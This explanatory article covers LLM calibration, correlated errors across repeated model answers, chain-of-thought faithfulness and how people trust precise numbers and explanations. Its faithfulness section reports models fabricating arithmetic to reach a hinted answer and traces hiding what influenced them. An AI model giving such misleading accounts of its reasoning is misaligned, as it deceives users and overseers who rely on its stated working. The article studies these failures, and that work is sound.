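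The best models' estimates were fairly accurate. Claude Opus 4.5 had a median error of about 23%, and Gemini 3 Pro's was between 16% and 21%. GPT-5.2's was 37% at its best setting, and some smaller models had median errors above 75%.

The models' ranges were far worse than their estimates. Their 95% ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time. The prompt's wording may explain some of that shortfall, since at least some questions asked for a "95% confidence interval," a phrase survey statisticians use for sampling error alone. The models may have reported that error, which is small in a large survey, instead of their own uncertainty.

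The models also tended to guess too low on one set of health questions. Their median answer was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%. Hobor and colleagues suggest that models default to low percentages when they are unsure about health statistics. Multiplying several such percentages would compound the error.

Models did better on forecasts. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 numbers that would appear in later news reports, such as the year's shortfall in the silver supply. The models could search older news articles first. Their ranges were widest where their estimates were least accurate, but they were still too narrow, especially for large quantities. When the true value was between 1 and 10, most models' ranges contained it more than 80% of the time, but for values above 100,000, most models' rates fell below 65%.

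| Test | Questions | Stated confidence | Ranges containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | Powers of ten, small models | 99% | about 65% on average |
| Hobor and colleagues | Population statistics | 95% | 9% to 44% |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | Numbers in future news | 90% | 62% to 79% |

The earlier calculation of the battery answer accepted each guess's 90% range and assumed independent errors, which gave 1,300 to 14,600 batteries. But GPT-5.4's 90% forecast ranges contained the truth 75% of the time. If the battery ranges were equally overconfident and the errors followed a bell curve, the 90% range for the answer would have to widen to about 800 to 24,000.

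Specifying a confidence level in the prompt improved coverage. When Qin and Andriushchenko left out the 90% level, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75% to 68%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 74% to 67%. A user who asks about batteries normally doesn't specify a level, or even ask for a range.

The evidence on newer models concerns other kinds of question. On factual questions, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence for most of its answers and was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was much closer to calibrated. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of settling each of 87 open conjectures in mathematics. Its estimates averaged 62%, and it settled nine. The estimates did help to rank the conjectures. In pairs of one conjecture it settled and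 one it didn't, the settled one had the higher estimate about 71% of the time.

### What is a model's guess worth?

Another way to judge a guess is by how much data it could replace. *OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked six models to estimate 178 statistics about jobs, company finance and health, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The models answered with probability distributions, which give a central estimate and show how far the true value might be from it. The researchers compared each estimate with one based on a few randomly chosen records from the same data.

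The researchers conclude that a model's estimate is about as accurate as one based on five records. OpenAI's o4-mini came closer to the truth than a five-record estimate on 74% of the health questions, 51% of the finance questions and 37% of the job questions. It came closer than a 30-record estimate on only 38% of the health questions and 9% of the job questions.

How useful a sample of five is depends on the quantity being estimated. Five people's weights give a rough idea of the average, because most adults have similar weights. But five residents are too few to estimate what share of a city owns an e-bike, since if 7% do, there is a 70% chance that none of the five does.

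The models' confidence was a poor guide to how accurate their estimates were. Estimates with narrower distributions tended to be more accurate on the health questions, but not reliably on the jobs or finance questions. So even a reader who knew the model's confidence in each input often couldn't have used it to find the inaccurate ones.

Still, adding o4-mini's distribution to the sampled records usually gave a better answer than the records alone. A city could likewise treat the model's 7% as a starting point that a small survey would soon outweigh.

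### When thirty answers agree

A user who doubts the battery answer might ask again or ask another model. If the replies are all around 4,000, the figure seems more reliable. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* tested whether such agreement is evidence of accuracy, using 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 estimation questions.

The study splits the error in each answer into two parts, measured in powers of ten:

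error of one answer = the model's average error on that question + that answer's own deviation

Averaging many answers shrinks the second part, because the deviations cancel. It doesn't touch the first, which every answer from that model has in common. Across the questions, the first part made up about 91% of the variance in the errors. By the standard formula for correlated measurements, 30 answers are then worth:

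30 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.906) = 1.10 independent answers

The measured gain was just as small. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, whereas averaging 30 answers with independent, unbiased errors would have reduced it by at least 74%.

In the battery question, if the model has learned that e-bike ownership is 7% when it is really 2%, each new run will probably start from a figure near 7%. The runs agree because they share this mistake, even though none had access to the others' output.

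Different models also made similar mistakes. The correlation between single answers from different models was 0.59, so 30 such answers are equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, and the typical model switched at around two million. This tendency explains only a small part of the shared error. The rest may come from similar training text, how the questions were written, or mistakes in the answer key, although removing the suspicious questions made little difference.

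When models in teams of five saw one another's replies over two rounds of discussion, their disagreement fell by 93% but their shared error stayed the same. For most of the models, at least three of the five team members ended up with exactly the same number on half or more of the questions. Someone who saw only these final answers would think the result had been well checked.

These were small and medium-sized models with their longer reasoning switched off, so the figures may not hold for the leading commercial models. Averaging helps more when a model's answers vary widely. It reduced one model's error by 22% on 15 questions about objects in containers, similar to the one about the chickpea jar.

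### Does working through the steps improve the answer?

A reader may also trust a calculation because the model seems to have thought harder. Experiments with people found that breaking an estimate into parts helped most when the quantity was very large. For models, the most direct comparison comes from forecasting. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave four models 100 yes-or-no questions about events in December 2024. A control prompt asked only for a probability, and 37 other prompts added instructions.

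The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The four models averaged between 0.21 and 0.23.

| Prompt | Change in Brier score | Average distance from 50%, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Probability only | – | 13.4 |
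| Reason step by step | −0.011 | 17.2 |
| Start from how often similar events happen | −0.011 | 15.9 |
| Make a Fermi estimate | +0.008 | 17.2 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 19.9 |

The first two instructions improved the forecasts slightly, but the gains were not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of prompts. The Fermi prompt, the closest to the battery calculation, did not improve the forecasts. Asking for Bayesian reasoning made them significantly worse. A second study, which included the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, also found no prompt that reliably helped.

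All four instructions moved the forecasts further from 50% but made them at best slightly more accurate. The more extreme forecasts still look better informed, as 80% does compared with 60%.

Bayesian updating shows how guessed inputs could have this effect. A forecaster starts with the odds of an event and, for each piece of evidence, multiplies them by how many times more likely that evidence would be if the event were going to happen than if it weren't. A 20% chance is odds of 0.25. If a model guesses that each of two news reports is three times as likely if the event is coming, the odds become 0.25 × 3 × 3 = 2.25, or a 69% chance. If it guesses twice as likely instead, the result is 50%. And if both reports repeat the same rumor, it has counted one piece of evidence twice. Schoenegger and colleagues' results don't show whether this is what went wrong.

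An appendix by Epstein and colleagues describes a more general reason why showing working can make a model overconfident. Before the model writes anything about batteries, many answers are possible. Once it writes "7% of residents own an e-bike", the later steps use that rate and no other. After four such guesses, only one answer fits the arithmetic. The uncertainty remains, because a different first guess would have led to a different answer. In theory, sampling many separate chains of reasoning and looking at the spread of their answers could recover that uncertainty, although the shared errors just described would remain.

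The evidence on whether longer hidden reasoning improves estimates is mixed. Hobor and colleagues varied how much the models reasoned before answering and found no consistent improvement, although GPT-5.2's median error fell from 71% at the lowest setting to 39% at the middle one. Renda and colleagues found no meaningful effect. In Qin and Andriushchenko's test, more reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73% but produced no lasting improvement for GPT-5.1.

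In one version of the task in the shared-errors study, the models listed their factors and a calculator multiplied them. This ruled out multiplication mistakes, yet the average error rose by a factor of about 3.5 (0.54 powers of ten). The share of answers wrong by a factor of more than 100 rose from 52% to 67%. The study's explanation is that multiplying several wrong factors can give an answer further from the truth than one wrong intuition.

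In the ordinary version, the models were prompted to write the answer before the factors. A reader would naturally take the factors as the source of the answer, even though the model wrote them afterwards.

### Did the guesses produce the answer?

Researchers can't tell from the text of a trace whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer, so they change the question or the trace and see how the model responds. One common test adds a hint to the question, such as "the answer is C." If the model switches to C, the hint had an effect, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions it. Another test deletes or alters a step in the trace and lets the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on that step.

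*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews such tests. In one study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's about 39%. Another found that R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek V3, a non-reasoning model from the same company. Training a model to reason may therefore make its text more faithful, though the text still often omits what influenced the answer.

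Deleting steps gave similar results. In one case, a model wrote that the square root of 144 is 12 because 12 × 12 = 144. When the researchers removed that line, the model still answered 12. In another case, a model wrote that the long side of a triangle was 16, then used the correct value of 13 in the next step without comment.

The case most like the battery answer is a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4." The model invented several steps of arithmetic to reach the number it had been given, including the claim that the result was 4 because a cosine was 0.8 and 4/5 is 0.8. A user could accidentally prompt the same behavior, for example by mentioning an article that put the number of discarded batteries at about 4,000.

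Barez and colleagues argue that these failures are to be expected because a language model processes many things in parallel, often with several routes to the same answer, and a written chain of steps can describe only one of them. They conclude that a trace is not enough to explain a model's behavior without further checks. In their sample of 1,000 recent papers that use traces, about a quarter treated the traces as a way to interpret the model.

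Their argument is strongest for problems that a model can solve without writing anything down, such as finding the square root of 144. Few models could get from 900,000 people to 4,366 batteries that way. A figure that exact almost certainly came from multiplying the five numbers, but the reader can't see how the model chose them.

The model may have estimated ownership separately, settled on 7%, done the same for the other inputs and accepted the resulting total. Or it may have started with a sense that a few thousand sounded right and picked inputs that led there. The reply would look the same either way, but the calculation is evidence for the total, however weak, only if the model chose the inputs without aiming for that total.

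To tell these apart, a researcher could change the 7% in the model's working to 3.5% and let the model continue. If the answer depends on the guesses, the total should fall to about 2,183. If the model instead doubles the replacement rate and gets back to 4,366, it was choosing guesses to fit the total. Similarly, if the ownership rate varied from 3% to 12% between repeated runs while the total stayed near 4,000, the other guesses must have been changing to compensate. The tests that Barez and colleagues describe mostly use problems with a definite answer, so they don't show how often models fit their guesses to a total when estimating.

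The wording around a guess can also mislead. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared how decisive each step of a trace sounded with measures of the model's internal confidence, such as how often it wrote a consistent step when it tried again. The two matched poorly, and training models to reason didn't by itself improve the match. A small version of DeepSeek R1 solved 63% of a set of olympiad mathematics problems, and its traces scored 0.83 for decisiveness on a scale from 0 to 1. On a much harder set of expert questions, it got only 6% right, but its traces still scored 0.68. The measures of internal confidence also disagreed with one another, so the size of the mismatch is uncertain. Even so, an unhedged statement that 7% of residents own an e-bike is weak evidence that the model would give the same figure again.

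### What is an unfaithful calculation good for?

Barez and colleagues acknowledge the view that an explanation can be useful even if the model reached its answer another way. For example, a doctor can compare a model's stated reasons for a diagnosis with the patient's symptoms. Similarly, a reader of the battery estimate can look up the ownership rate, or notice that the calculation leaves out batteries inside scrapped bikes. These examples don't show how people actually respond to visible reasoning, but readers can check the inputs only if the model shows them.

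A model's answer can be more accurate when the working shown didn't produce it. In the shared-errors study, using a calculator to compute the totals from the factors made them worse. A model that adjusts its factors to reach a plausible total may be using knowledge that it couldn't express as separate factors.

When a model has adjusted its inputs to reach a particular total, correcting only one of them can make the total less accurate. Suppose the city really does discard 4,366 batteries a year, as the model estimated. The model assumed an ownership rate of 7% and that owners replace 18% of their batteries each year, but the true figures are 3.5% and 36%. The two errors cancel, so the total is right. A reader who finds a survey and corrects only the ownership rate gets 2,183, which is half the true number.

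## Do people take precise numbers as a sign of knowledge?

A listener can learn something from how exact a figure is, because someone who says that a train leaves at 8:52 has probably checked the timetable, while someone who says "around nine" may be guessing. Welsh, Navarro and Begg (2011) analyzed estimates that people made under uncertainty and found that those with more significant figures tended to be more accurate and to be given with more confidence. The number of significant figures also carried information that people's confidence ratings did not.

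A model can produce a precise number without knowing much about the subject. In the battery answer, multiplying the inputs gives four digits however little the model knows about them. If it had guessed that 2% of residents own an e-bike instead of 7%, the answer would have been 1,247, which looks as well informed as 4,366. Treating precision as a sign of knowledge works fairly well with people, but a reader who does the same with a model could credit it with knowledge it doesn't have.

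### Choosing an adviser by the last digit

Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014) tested whether people treat exact figures as a sign of confidence. In their first experiment, described in InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, 187 undergraduates read ten questions with answers and judged how confident the person answering each one had been. They judged people who gave exact answers, such as 2,611 miles, to be more confident than people who gave round ones, such as 2,600 miles.

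In the second experiment, 163 paid participants played a game modeled on the television show *The Price Is Right*. They estimated the prices of three objects after seeing suggestions from audience members. Then they chose which audience members would help them with later prices, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Psychological Science*. They were more likely to choose people who had given exact suggestions, such as $63, than people who had given round ones, such as $60.

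If the object costs $90, the two suggestions are about equally bad. But a player could prefer the person who said $63 as an adviser and still ignore much of what that person said next, so choosing an adviser doesn't show that the player would accept a wrong answer.

The preference may also depend on whether people find out who was right. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) cite earlier research in which people preferred overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones, at least when they couldn't easily learn how accurate the advisers were. Oppenheimer told InvestmentNews that a more specific claim is easier to get wrong, and that some legal research suggests people become more skeptical of someone who was confident and mistaken. Someone who asks a model about discarded batteries will probably never learn the true number, so a precise but wrong answer is unlikely to make them trust the model less.

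Schultze and Loschelder (2020), in *How numeric advice precision affects advice taking*, measured how much people used advice in a preregistered experiment with 195 participants. They compared two predictions. Suppose an adviser estimates a number of batteries as 4,000, 4,400, 4,370, 4,366 or 4,366.2. The first prediction is that people use the advice more as it becomes more exact. The second is that they do so only up to a point, and that 4,366.2 backfires because nobody could know a number of batteries to one decimal place.

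The results favored the first prediction. People used advice more when it was more precise, and the predicted backlash did not appear. Schultze and Loschelder describe the relationship as "not a strong monotone" one, so each extra digit did not necessarily add to the effect.

They also found that people who rated the advice as better used it more, and that these ratings statistically accounted for the effect of precision. This fits the idea that people treat digits as a sign of quality but doesn't prove it, because the researchers varied the precision of the advice but not how good people thought it was. Someone who already found a figure plausible might have rated it highly and moved toward it for that reason.

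### When extra digits backfire

The prediction of a backlash came from research on negotiation. *The Too-Much-Precision Effect* (2016) reports five experiments with 1,320 experts and amateurs, who negotiated in areas such as real estate, jewelry and cars. A more exact opening price had more influence on amateurs' responses, but with experts the influence rose at first and then fell, because they took too much precision as a sign of incompetence.

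The backlash among experts did not occur when the person making the offer gave reasons that made them seem more competent. A model's working also gives reasons for an exact number. A waste engineer who saw only "4,366" might wonder how anyone could know that, but the list of multiplications explains where the digits came from and might remove the suspicion. The result on offers is one of the few findings about precision and a rationale together, but it may not apply to estimates of discarded batteries, which are supposed to match a fact, whereas a seller can ask any price.

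Knowing about the effect may not protect people from it. Thorsteinson (2021), in *Knowledge of precise offers as a negotiating tactic*, asked participants to imagine a job offer with a salary of either $40,000 or $39,982. Some of those offered $39,982 also read that companies sometimes use overly precise offers to keep counteroffers down, and that this company might be doing so. These are the results from the 292 participants in the first of three studies:

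| Offer | Would negotiate | Average counteroffer | Raise requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 29% | $46,416 | $6,416 |
| $39,982 | 40% | $43,800 | $3,818 |
| $39,982, with a warning | 57% | $43,372 | $3,390 |

The warning made people more willing to negotiate, but it didn't lead them to ask for more. If the same happens with estimates, a user who knows that the digits in 4,366 are spurious might be more willing to question the figure but still settle on an estimate close to it.

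The salary result also raises doubts about why exact numbers are influential. People may think the speaker is more knowledgeable, or an exact number may make them think in smaller steps. After seeing "$5,000," someone might adjust by hundreds of dollars, but after "$4,988" by tens, and so end up closer to the original number without thinking the speaker knows more. Thorsteinson measured both perceived competence and the size of people's steps in the first study, and neither explained the smaller counteroffers. Perceived fairness of the offer explained them better, though in that study only among people who had read the warning. So a person can move toward an exact figure without trusting its source more, and a high weight of advice is not enough to show greater trust.

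### Does it matter that a machine gave the number?

An exact number is a sign of knowledge only if someone chose to be exact. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people in conversation expect one another to be truthful, relevant and as informative as the situation requires. On that view, a listener assumes that a speaker who says $29.75 had a reason not to say $30.

*The power of precise numbers* (Zhang and Schwarz, 2013) tested this account in three studies. Exact numbers influenced people's later estimates more than round ones, but only when the numbers came from a human who could be expected to follow these norms and the precision was relevant to the task. In one study, people saw a product's price and estimated what the retailer had paid for it. An exact price had more influence than a round one if the retailer had supplied it, but not if a computer had generated it. An earlier paper,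 *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days* (Zhang and Schwarz, 2012), found that people had more confidence in an estimate given in finer units, unless they had reason to doubt that the speaker was being cooperative.

Despite these results, users may well interpret a chatbot's numbers as they would a person's. The automated procedure in the 2013 study had no apparent intention to communicate anything, whereas a chatbot answers the user's question in full sentences and explains itself when asked.

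Some evidence suggests that they do. Kim, Giroux and Lee (2021) ran five studies on how consumers respond to information from AI. People evaluated the information more favorably and were more inclined to act on it when it was in a precise format. In three of the studies, trust statistically accounted for the effect. The size of the effect depended on how accurate the AI's information was and, in another study, on the quality of the products it recommended.

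This result may differ from the 2013 one because the studies presented the machine differently. When a computer generates a price, people can see it as a random number generator, but an AI that recommends products is there to inform them. Kim and colleagues' work concerns marketing and predates ChatGPT, so it only indirectly supports the idea that a chatbot's exact totals raise trust. Its participants also judged product information, where an exact figure could plausibly have come from a measurement.

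In a more recent student thesis, *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, Su showed 227 people a chatbot conversation about account security or face masks. In the precise version, the chatbot gave short numbered steps. In the supportive version, it gave similar steps with sympathetic comments and questions. Trust in the chatbot's competence was about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale in the precise version, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.079). The versions did not differ in how exact their numbers were, so the result is about businesslike wording.

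### An equation that means nothing

A model's answer contains a calculation as well as a number, and the calculation could impress a reader even if the number were round. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested an extreme case by adding mathematics unrelated to the surrounding text.

The participants were 200 American adults with a master's degree or doctorate and some experience of reading research. Each read two abstracts from published papers, one about food sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait and one about how a criminal record affects job seekers. They rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One abstract, chosen at random, ended with an extra sentence that presented an equation as a model of "sequential effects." The sentence came from a paper on reaction times, and neither abstract mentioned anything that the equation's symbols could stand for.

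Eriksson subtracted each person's rating of the unaltered abstract from their rating of the altered one. Randomly assigning the equation to one of the two papers cancels out any difference in quality between them. Suppose people would rate the first paper 70 and the second 60 without the equation, and the equation adds 5 points. The difference is 75 − 60 = 15 for people who see it in the first paper and 65 − 70 = −5 for those who see it in the second. The average is 5, the effect of the equation.

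| Field of degree | People | Average gain from the equation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The overall gain was statistically significant but small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. For people from the humanities and social sciences, the published figures give a 95% range for the gain of roughly 2 to 11 points. For those from mathematics, science and technology, the range is about −6 to 3, so the experiment can't rule out a small effect in either direction. The largest gain came from a mixed group of only 31 people.

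People who had read more than 100 research reports showed at least as strong an effect as those who had read 10 to 100. Eriksson suspects that people without mathematical training couldn't evaluate the equation, but notes that the groups may have differed in other ways. Eriksson also compares the result with an earlier experiment by Weisberg and colleagues, in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychological phenomena more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists.

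The battery calculation is far easier to understand than Eriksson's equation because it uses only school arithmetic and labels each number. But most readers can't judge whether it includes the right quantities, such as the batteries inside scrapped bikes. That takes knowledge of e-bikes and waste, which a mathematics degree wouldn't provide. If the nonsense equation worked because readers couldn't tell whether it belonged there, a clear calculation about an unfamiliar subject might have a similar effect even on people who are good with numbers.

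### Numbers instead of words

Intelligence agencies have long worried about making guesses look scientific. The U.S. Defense Intelligence Agency does not allow its analysts to express likelihood as percentages in their reports. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) calls this worry the "illusions-of-rigor" thesis and tests three forms of it. If numbers make a guess look better founded than it is, decision makers might be more willing to back a risky action. Numbers might instead strengthen their reactions in both directions, increasing support when the odds look good and reducing it when they look bad. Or decision makers might see less need to wait for more information.

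The researchers wrote scenarios about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and military aid. In each one, analysts estimated several probabilities, and the researchers randomly assigned participants to see these as words or as percentages. For example, some participants read that the hostages were "likely" to be at a compound in Syria, while others read that there was a 65% chance they were there. Each scenario had versions with unfavorable, middling and favorable odds. Participants rated their support for the action and their support for waiting on seven-point scales.

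In this table, a negative number means that people who saw percentages supported the action less than people who saw words.

| Participants | Unfavorable odds | Middling odds | Favorable odds | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 208 national security officials | −0.10 | −0.39 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| 1,458 people online | −0.39 | −0.75 | −0.16 | −0.45 |

None of the three predictions came true. Percentages did not increase support even when the odds were favorable. They significantly reduced overall support among the online participants, but among these officials the overall difference was close to zero and not significant (p = 0.49). A second group of 199 officials read only the hostage scenario with middling odds. Their average support was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with percentages, a significant difference of about half a standard deviation. Their support for waiting was higher with percentages (4.11)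 than with words (3.14).

Friedman and colleagues considered whether the percentages had simply confused people. Participants who saw percentages reported slightly more confidence in their decisions, but the difference was not significant.

This is strong evidence against the idea that numbers automatically make people reckless, but weaker evidence about how people read a model's calculation. That is partly because both versions of the hostage scenario stated that the analysts' judgments were subjective and their information incomplete. A model often writes something like "7% of residents own an e-bike" without any such warning. The percentages in the scenario were also all multiples of five, and 65% implies much less precision than 64.7%.

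The words and the percentages may also have meant different things to readers. The researchers had split the scale from 0 to 100% into seven equal parts, one for each phrase, so "unlikely" corresponded to 35%. But an earlier review of how people use these phrases, which Friedman and colleagues draw on elsewhere in the paper, puts "unlikely" at about 16%. In the hostage scenario, "unlikely" described the chance of harming innocent civilians, so readers who saw the percentage may have pictured a mission about twice as dangerous to civilians as readers who saw the word did. A scale showing all seven phrases in order would have reduced the mismatch, but probably not eliminated it.

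Percentages also let readers calculate a mission's overall chance of success. With middling odds, the hostages had a 65% chance of being at the compound, and if they were there, special forces had an 80% chance of rescuing them alive. Multiplying the two gives 52%, little better than a coin flip. "Likely" and "very likely" sound more encouraging, and readers can't multiply them. The experiment doesn't show whether participants made this calculation. If they did, the numbers made them more cautious by showing how uncertain the mission was.

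Research on credibility is also mixed. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (2019) tested an earlier finding that forecasters seem more credible when they use numbers. Forecasters seemed more credible with numbers in one case and with words in another, and in a third the format made no difference.

### People who produce the numbers

The same researchers found that giving estimates as numbers made people less accurate. They asked officials and online participants 35 questions, such as how likely it was that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Half of the participants answered in percentages and half chose one of the seven phrases. The researchers put both kinds of answer on the same scale and compared their Brier scores, the measure of squared error described earlier. The percentages scored 14% worse among officials and 11% worse among online participants.

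People gave more extreme estimates when they used percentages. Officials who did so gave answers that were on average 26 points from 50%, compared with 19 points for those who used words. Friedman and colleagues had suggested a possible reason beforehand. Someone who is nearly sure but wants to leave room for doubt might start from 100% and come down to 95%. Given a list of phrases, the same person might choose "very likely," which can cover probabilities as low as 80%.

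The difference matters when people are less reliable than they think. Suppose someone is right 75% of the time when they feel nearly sure. If they always say 95%, their average Brier score is:

0.75 × 0.05² + 0.25 × 0.95² = 0.23

If they always say 80%, it is:

0.75 × 0.20² + 0.25 × 0.80² = 0.19

Lower scores are better, so the more modest number scores better. Among participants who scored better than the median, percentages and words did not differ significantly. The gap also shrank to 6% for officials and 4% for online participants when the researchers scored the phrases by their usual meanings. Some of the apparent harm may therefore come from how the researchers translated words into numbers.

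In these experiments, numbers made people who read estimates more careful and people who wrote them more extreme. A user who asks a model about batteries reads estimates, but one who corrects the model's percentages with their own also writes them.

### Readers who take confidence as a bad sign

Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of problems whose intuitive answers are wrong. People who did poorly tended to see high confidence as a sign of expertise, while those who did well tended to see it as a sign of incompetence and regarded moderately confident forecasters as more expert. The pattern held for financial advice, product performance and sports results.

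The preference for moderate confidence disappeared when the situation seemed certain. A weather forecaster who is 99% sure of rain looks foolish if the forecast is for a month away, but not if it is already pouring. How certain the battery question seems may depend on what the reader focuses on. The number of batteries a city throws away is plainly hard to know, so a reflective reader might distrust 4,366. But a reader who is thinking about the multiplication might find an exact result appropriate, because 900,000 × 0.07 × 1.1 × 0.18 × 0.35 has only one right answer.

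Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers who made several predictions could seem more expert by being less confident on average, as long as their confidence varied from one prediction to the next. The battery answer states the known population and the guessed ownership rate with the same confidence. If the finding applies to models, that uniformity could make the model seem somewhat less credible. But the experiments varied how sure the forecasters said they were, and a reader may not see four digits as a statement of confidence.

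### A precise total is not the same as precise inputs

The findings seem to conflict only if "precision" means the same thing in all of them. Each comparison has a different counterpart in the battery answer:

| Comparison | What people did | Counterpart in the battery answer |
|---|---|---|
| $63 or $60 | Preferred the exact adviser | "4,366" or "about 4,000" |
| "65%" or "likely" | Supported risky actions less, in most groups | "7% of residents" or "a small share of residents" |
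| An equation or none | Rated the research higher, outside mathematics and science | The multiplication or no working |

A listener who hears $63 instead of $60 learns almost nothing new about the price, so the change can affect little besides their opinion of the adviser. Changing "likely" to 65% does add information. Someone who had taken "likely" to mean 85% learns that the chance of failure is more than twice what they thought, and has good reason to become more cautious. The equation in Eriksson's experiment gave the appearance of a method but added no information about the research.

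A model's answer can combine all of these, and their effects may conflict. If the model states the ownership rate as 7%, a reader can check it, but the last three digits of 4,366 can only make the model look better informed.

The experiments on digits concern the final figure an adviser gives, so they don't show how people respond to the precision of the intermediate estimates behind it. In the battery answer, only the total looks very exact. A model could instead have written that 7.3% of residents own an e-bike, with 1.12 batteries each, that owners replace 17.6% of batteries a year and that 34.8% of those enter the local waste. The total would be 4,507, and its four digits would look better supported, although the model would have no more information about e-bikes. With the rounder guesses, an attentive reader can at least see that the total is more exact than any of the guesses used to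 calculate it.

The hostage scenario is the closest of these experiments to a set of guessed inputs, because participants saw several estimated probabilities before deciding. But the analysts didn't combine them. Participants who wanted the overall chance of success had to work it out from the 65% and the 80%, and could see that both were judgments. A model would probably have multiplied the two and reported a 52% chance of success. That might have made the risk clearer, or it might have made two rough judgments look like a finding.

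## Why do explanations make people accept wrong answers?

The multiplications in the battery answer are also an explanation, because they give the reader a reason to believe 4,366. Experiments on explanations are more common than those on exact figures, and in many of them, people accepted more of an AI's answers, including wrong ones, when the AI explained them. Few of those explanations involved guessed quantities, so the results apply to the battery answer only if readers treat a calculation much like any other explanation.

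### Evidence from before chatbots

Researchers hoped that explanations would help people catch an AI's mistakes by revealing bad reasons for its recommendations. Early experiments didn't establish this. People made better decisions when the AI explained itself, but the AI was much more accurate than they were, as Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* In one experiment, people recognized fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the AI's help, while the AI alone reached 87%. Anything that makes people agree with such an AI more often will make them more accurate, even if they aren't thinking about the explanations.

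Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI did about as well as people. In two tasks, participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, and the AI was right 84% of the time. In a third, they answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI got 65% right, and people working alone got 67%. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

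The explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy. On the beer reviews, participants were right 89% of the time when they saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of its answer. But on both the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly canceled out.

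Of these tasks, the logic questions are the most like reading a chatbot's answer. The researchers wrote the arguments themselves, using the same tone and length for right and wrong options, so readers could not tell which to believe by how polished they were.

When the AI was wrong about a book review, explanations raised people's accuracy by about 5% over showing its confidence alone. Most people could judge those reviews correctly without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the AI make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less. Participants also found out after each review whether they had been right. Someone who asks a model how many batteries a city discards can't judge the answer without help and doesn't find out afterward whether it was right.

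### The same pattern with language models

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) began *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* by watching 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Its first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and the participant ended up agreeing with it in nine of those. Their average confidence in those nine answers was 6.15 on a seven-point scale, slightly higher than the 5.97 for the right answers they accepted.

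One of the questions resembles the battery calculation. The participant has to work out how many grains of rice go on the last square of a Go board if the first square gets one grain and each square after that gets twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. The participant accepted its answer at first and discovered the mistake only after checking sources.

An error like that can be enormous. If a model counts the 361 points where the lines on the board cross instead of the 324 squares between them, its answer will be 2³⁷ (about 137 billion) times too large, even if its arithmetic is correct.

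Kim and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An invented model called Theta got half the questions right and half wrong, but participants didn't know the proportion. The researchers varied whether Theta's responses included an explanation and whether they included links to sources. They got the explanations by asking ChatGPT why the right or the wrong answer was correct.

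| Response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 53.8% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 51.4% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 48.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 49.0% |

The last column follows from the other two because each person saw equal numbers of right and wrong answers. When answers came without explanations or sources, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

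Explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and wrong answers. Acceptance of wrong answers without sources rose from 78.2% to 82.8%, a small enough increase that it could be chance. Averaged over responses with and without sources, acceptance of wrong answers rose from 73.2% to 79.9%, which is less likely to be chance.

False trust fell slightly because the explanations led people to accept more right answers as well as more wrong ones. Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the two increases, so there is no clear sign that the explanations made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Still, people who saw an explanation without sources answered 47.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 44.5% for people who saw only the answer.

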